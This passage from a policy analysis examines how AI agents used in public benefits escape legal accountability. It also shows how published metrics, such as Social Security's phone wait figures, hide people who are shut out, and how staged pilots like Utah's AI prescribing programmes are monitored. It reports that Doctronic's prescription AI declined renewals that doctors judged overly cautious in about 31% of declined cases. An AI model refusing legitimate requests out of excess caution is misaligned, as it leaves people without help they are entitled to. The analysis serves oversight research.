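| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if staff rely heavily on it |
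| Britain's 2025 act | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if human involvement is not meaningful |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Possibly covered if it assesses the person's own eligibility | Often exempt as a narrow procedural task | Usually covered |
| US budget office memo | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it is a principal basis for a federal decision |

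If a department's agent wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify and they never apply, the department has made no formal decision, so the person gets no letter giving reasons and has nothing to appeal. The AI Act might classify the agent as high-risk if it asked about the person's income and household before answering, because it would then be evaluating their eligibility. A chatbot that only explained the general rules would probably not be high-risk, even if the person drew the same wrong conclusion.

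The AI Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people (use personal data to assess or predict something about them). Copying an address into a form would probably qualify. Choosing which of a claimant's answers to include could affect the award, so the exemption would be harder to justify. Nowak points out that the provision covers public authorities and organisations acting on their behalf, so it would usually not cover a charity's own tool or a consumer chatbot that someone used to complete a claim.

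When an AI agent fills in a form, the claimant becomes the human overseer because they have to declare the answers true. An agency could later treat the agent's mistake as the claimant's false statement. Green's concern about blaming frontline staff for a system's errors would then apply to the claimant.

The rules work better when an agent advises an official, but agencies may still describe the agent as mere support. Amsterdam stated in its register entry for Smart Check that the tool involved no automated decision-making, because several employees would examine a flagged application. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a similar claim about Avola, a benefits tool that encodes legal rules. It calls the promise of caseworker discretion a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may assume that the software simply applies the law and so needs little checking.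 The paper analyses possible hazards and does not measure how often caseworkers defer to Avola.

An agent's summary of a conversation could influence an official more than a score would, even if the agent recommended nothing. A claimant could argue, following the SCHUFA ruling, that the official drew strongly on the summary, but would first need to know what the summary left out.

A government could close part of this gap by giving claimants the summary and letting them correct it before an official decides. If its own agent tells someone they do not qualify, the government could also treat that as a decision, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The agent could still give general information about the rules without issuing a formal notice after every answer.

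## How would a government notice that an AI channel was shutting people out?

A government could easily fail to notice, because most performance figures describe people who got through. Someone who gives up halfway leaves no refusal for an auditor to check and no appeal for a tribunal to hear. To find these people, officials have to compare how many people finish with how many start, and with how many were entitled but never tried. They also need separate results for small groups, because a channel can work badly for a small group and still have a high average.

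### People missing from the records

In 2019 a journalist asked DWP what share of the 1.2 million people on Universal Credit had first claimed by some means other than the website. HuffPost UK's *DWP Holds No Data On People Who Can’t Claim For Universal Credit* reports that the department did not hold this information and sent its survey of early claimants instead. Even that figure would have covered only people who eventually managed to claim. The article also describes a woman who was locked out of her online account several times and then failed to submit her form correctly. She did not realise this for several weeks, had no income, and was searching bins for food at night before a charity stepped in. Because she had not submitted a claim, DWP never issued a refusal that she could appeal.

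India has far more data on failed attempts. Policy Circle puts the failure rate of Aadhaar's biometric checks at about 6.5%. It reports that the government has logs from individual devices but publishes no breakdown by group and does not use the logs to monitor welfare. The failure rate does not show how many people went without benefits, since many succeed on a second try. Jharkhand households with no linked Aadhaar number suffered most from the fingerprint checks, but they might not appear in such logs because the device listed nobody to scan.

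An AI agent could produce better evidence than either system, since a transcript shows what a person asked, what answer they got and where they stopped. But if the agent wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify and they close the window, the software may log the question as answered. Officials would have to read a sample of the conversations logged this way to find these mistakes. Claimants would also need assurance that fraud investigators could not use the transcripts.

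### What Social Security's phone figures leave out

In October 2026 the US Social Security Administration announced the best performance in its history. The average answer time on its national phone line was 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year, down from 28 minutes two years earlier (Newsroom America, *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Automation handled 40% of calls. Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average answer time of 0.6 minutes for July.

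The published average is not the time a typical caller waits to speak to someone. The agency's watchdog audited the figures for the previous fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, in SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors found that the agency had calculated its figures correctly. But its method counts anyone who immediately accepts the offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, and leaves out people who hang up. The audit also gives the fuller figures:

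| Average wait | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published "average speed of answer" | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Callers who stayed on hold until someone answered | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Callers who waited for a callback | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

Over the whole year, staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and 23.8 million through callbacks. Those on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), and callbacks took about 109 minutes. The average wait across both groups was about 95 minutes, roughly six times the published figure. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold, but people can miss the call while they are at work. The agency also cancelled any callback it had not made by the end of the day.

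All three waits in the table fell sharply during 2025, partly because the agency had about 1,000 field office employees a day answering the national line from July. The auditors did not examine how this affected the offices. In ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), critics argue that staff moves and greater reliance on online services have shifted the bottlenecks elsewhere. The agency's commissioner rejects this and says that no field offices have closed.

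The figures for 2026 may be closer to what callers experience, but it is impossible to tell from the average alone. During the audited year, the phone system offered a callback only when the estimated wait was more than five minutes. If that rule still applies, an average of 0.6 minutes could mean that almost everyone got through at once, or that almost everyone who faced a queue took a callback and was counted as waiting zero minutes. The average callback wait would show which explanation is right, but the agency removed it from its public website in 2025. Nextgov reports that the commissioner told lawmakers the agency had changed its figures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

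The 40% figure for automation is even harder to interpret, because a call can be handled without solving the caller's problem. In the audited year, automation handled 35 million calls, some of them through a chatbot that could answer 74 common questions. The agency recorded a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up before giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asked a question, got a useless answer and hung up could apparently count as served. If they rang three times, they could count as three callers served, because the agency's total added up calls.

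A survey after each call could have revealed some of these failures, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take one. Of those who answered, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem at first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated system had to find a feedback form on the agency's website, and those whom the system had served worst may have been the least likely to do so.

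Outsiders can check a phone line by calling it. Staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for the audit, called in June 2025 and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes without taking a callback. Many of their calls dropped. The published average that month was 13 minutes, and the auditors later put the average time on hold at about 65 minutes. Test calls are too few to give a precise average, but testers can record whether the answers were right. A government could test an AI agent in the same way, using invented claimants whose correct entitlement it already knows.

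### How a good average hides a bad channel

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* counts 528.1 million successfully completed online transactions in 2025, well above the target of 451 million. That count can rise every year even if a growing share of people fail. The agency plans to replace the count with a percentage target, which would reveal failures only if the percentage is based on all the transactions people start.

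Even a proper completion rate can mislead. Suppose 100,000 people start a claim through an AI agent, and 5,000 of them belong to a group that has trouble using it, such as people with a speech impairment or speakers of a language that the agent handles badly. If only 70% of that group finish, but 97.4% of everyone else does, the overall completion rate is about 96% (0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 97.4). About 4,000 people fail to finish, and 1,500 of them come from that group.

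The average can also stay steady or improve while things get worse for that group:

| | Other users | Group making up 5% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 97.4% | 70% | 96.0% |
| After an update that helps most users but not the group | 98.5% | 50% | 96.1% |
| After everyone in the group stops trying | 97.4% | No users | 97.4% |

The last row is the most worrying because the service reports its best result after shutting out 5,000 people. A manager with a completion target would have no reason to look for them.

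A random sample of 400 users would include only about 20 people from the group, so by chance alone their measured completion rate could fall between about 50% and 90%. Sampling 400 people from the group itself would narrow that range to about 65% to 75%. But the department may not know who belongs to the group, because a claim form doesn't have to record whether someone reads poorly. To find them, it could ask an optional question, use disability information it already holds, or recruit testers through charities.

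### Measures that would show harm

Completion rates by group cover only people who start a claim, so officials need other measures too. Abandoned claims are easy to count, but the count doesn't separate people who found a job from those who couldn't complete the form, as with Universal Credit's unfinished registrations. Officials can phone a random sample and ask why they stopped, as DWP did with people who had not moved from older benefits. They would also need another way to reach people without a phone, who may have had the most trouble.

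Repeat contacts help test claims that automation has handled a problem. If many people call again within a week about the same matter, the agent is probably not solving it. The count has to cover every channel, because someone who gives up on the agent and goes to an office can appear as a success in the agent's records and a new visitor in the office's. A low count is ambiguous, since people also stop calling when they give up on getting help.

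Comparing benefit records with household surveys is the only one of these measures that includes people who never made contact. The surveys estimate how many people are entitled, and the records show how many are paid. But surveys take time and have wide margins of error. If a million people are entitled and an agent shuts out 10,000 of them, take-up falls by one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. The comparison is better at detecting a failure as large as Indiana's 15% fall in food aid enrolment. A government could make smaller effects easier to detect by introducing the agent in randomly chosen areas first. It could then interview people there, whether or not they had used the agent, to see who had lost out, as researchers did in the Jharkhand trial.

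Officials can also have someone re-examine a random sample of the cases the system turned away. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why this is worth doing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined the other 28%. Doctors reviewed both kinds of decision and considered 31% of the declined cases overly cautious. In 3% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, neither the first nor the second doctor found it appropriate on the information gathered.

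For every 1,000 requests, that means about 87 cases of excessive caution and about 22 doubtful approvals. A review that looked only at approvals would have missed the more common error. The numbers are rough because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has started an independent review. The patients could still turn to a human doctor, but a claimant turned away by a benefits agent might leave. A benefits agency would therefore have to sample informal refusals too, such as a chat in which the agent said that applying was not worthwhile.

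### Introducing an agent in stages

A government can limit the damage from problems it has not foreseen by starting with few users, checking every case and relaxing the checks only when results are good. Utah's AI office, which can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to test a product, uses this approach for medicine. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first-time acne prescriptions. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

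1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case in which the AI handed the patient to a person or the patient had a side effect.

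To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women or people with severe acne. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, then pause automatic prescribing and have doctors review every case again. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

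These conditions are strong because the company and the state agreed on them before anyone had an interest in explaining away a bad result. The state can also go back to full review, because doctors are still available to do it. A benefits agency would lose that option if it closed its phone line when it launched the agent. Indiana also introduced its call centres in waves, but had moved most counties to them before it halted the expansion.

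### Failures that pass the thresholds

Five hundred patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If a serious problem affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will have it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Even if none of the 500 has the problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Utah may reasonably accept that uncertainty for mild acne treated with creams. But for a benefit with a million claimants, a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 people losing money they need for food or rent.

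The 95% threshold is a poor safeguard against failures concentrated in a small group. An agent that is right for 70% of a group that makes up 5% of users, and for 97.4% of everyone else, would agree with its reviewers 96% of the time and pass. The first 100 patients would include only about five members of that group. If the group were 1% of users, there would be more than a one in three chance that the first 100 patients included none of its members.

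Sampling 10% of cases makes scattered errors harder to find. If ten people a month receive a wrong decision, a random 10% sample will miss all ten in about one month in three. Reviewing every complaint and side effect helps detect harm that patients notice, but it is less useful for detecting exclusion, because people wrongly told that they don't qualify may believe it and not complain.

Some people never appear in the figures. Nolla's patients must be adults who can use an app, verify their identity, complete a face scan from five angles and pay a monthly fee. Even perfect agreement with the doctors would leave out people who cannot complete the scan. This omission matters less for an optional acne service than it would for a benefit with no other way to apply, because acne patients can still see a dermatologist.

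Utah has already fixed one weakness of this kind in the Doctronic pilot. The company could originally move to lighter checks after 250 prescriptions in total, on average little more than one for each of the 191 drugs the AI covered, so a good result could have come almost entirely from the most common medicines. Each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before its own checks can be relaxed, and the state must still approve the move. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live.

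A benefits agency could apply the same rule to people by requiring a minimum number of reviewed cases and a minimum completion rate for each language the agent supports and for claimants with different disabilities. If a group's completion rate fell below its minimum, the agency would move those claimants from the agent to staff, even if the overall average was excellent. Small groups would take a long time to reach the required number of cases, so the agency would have to keep their existing channel open longer or recruit enough of them to test the agent before launch.
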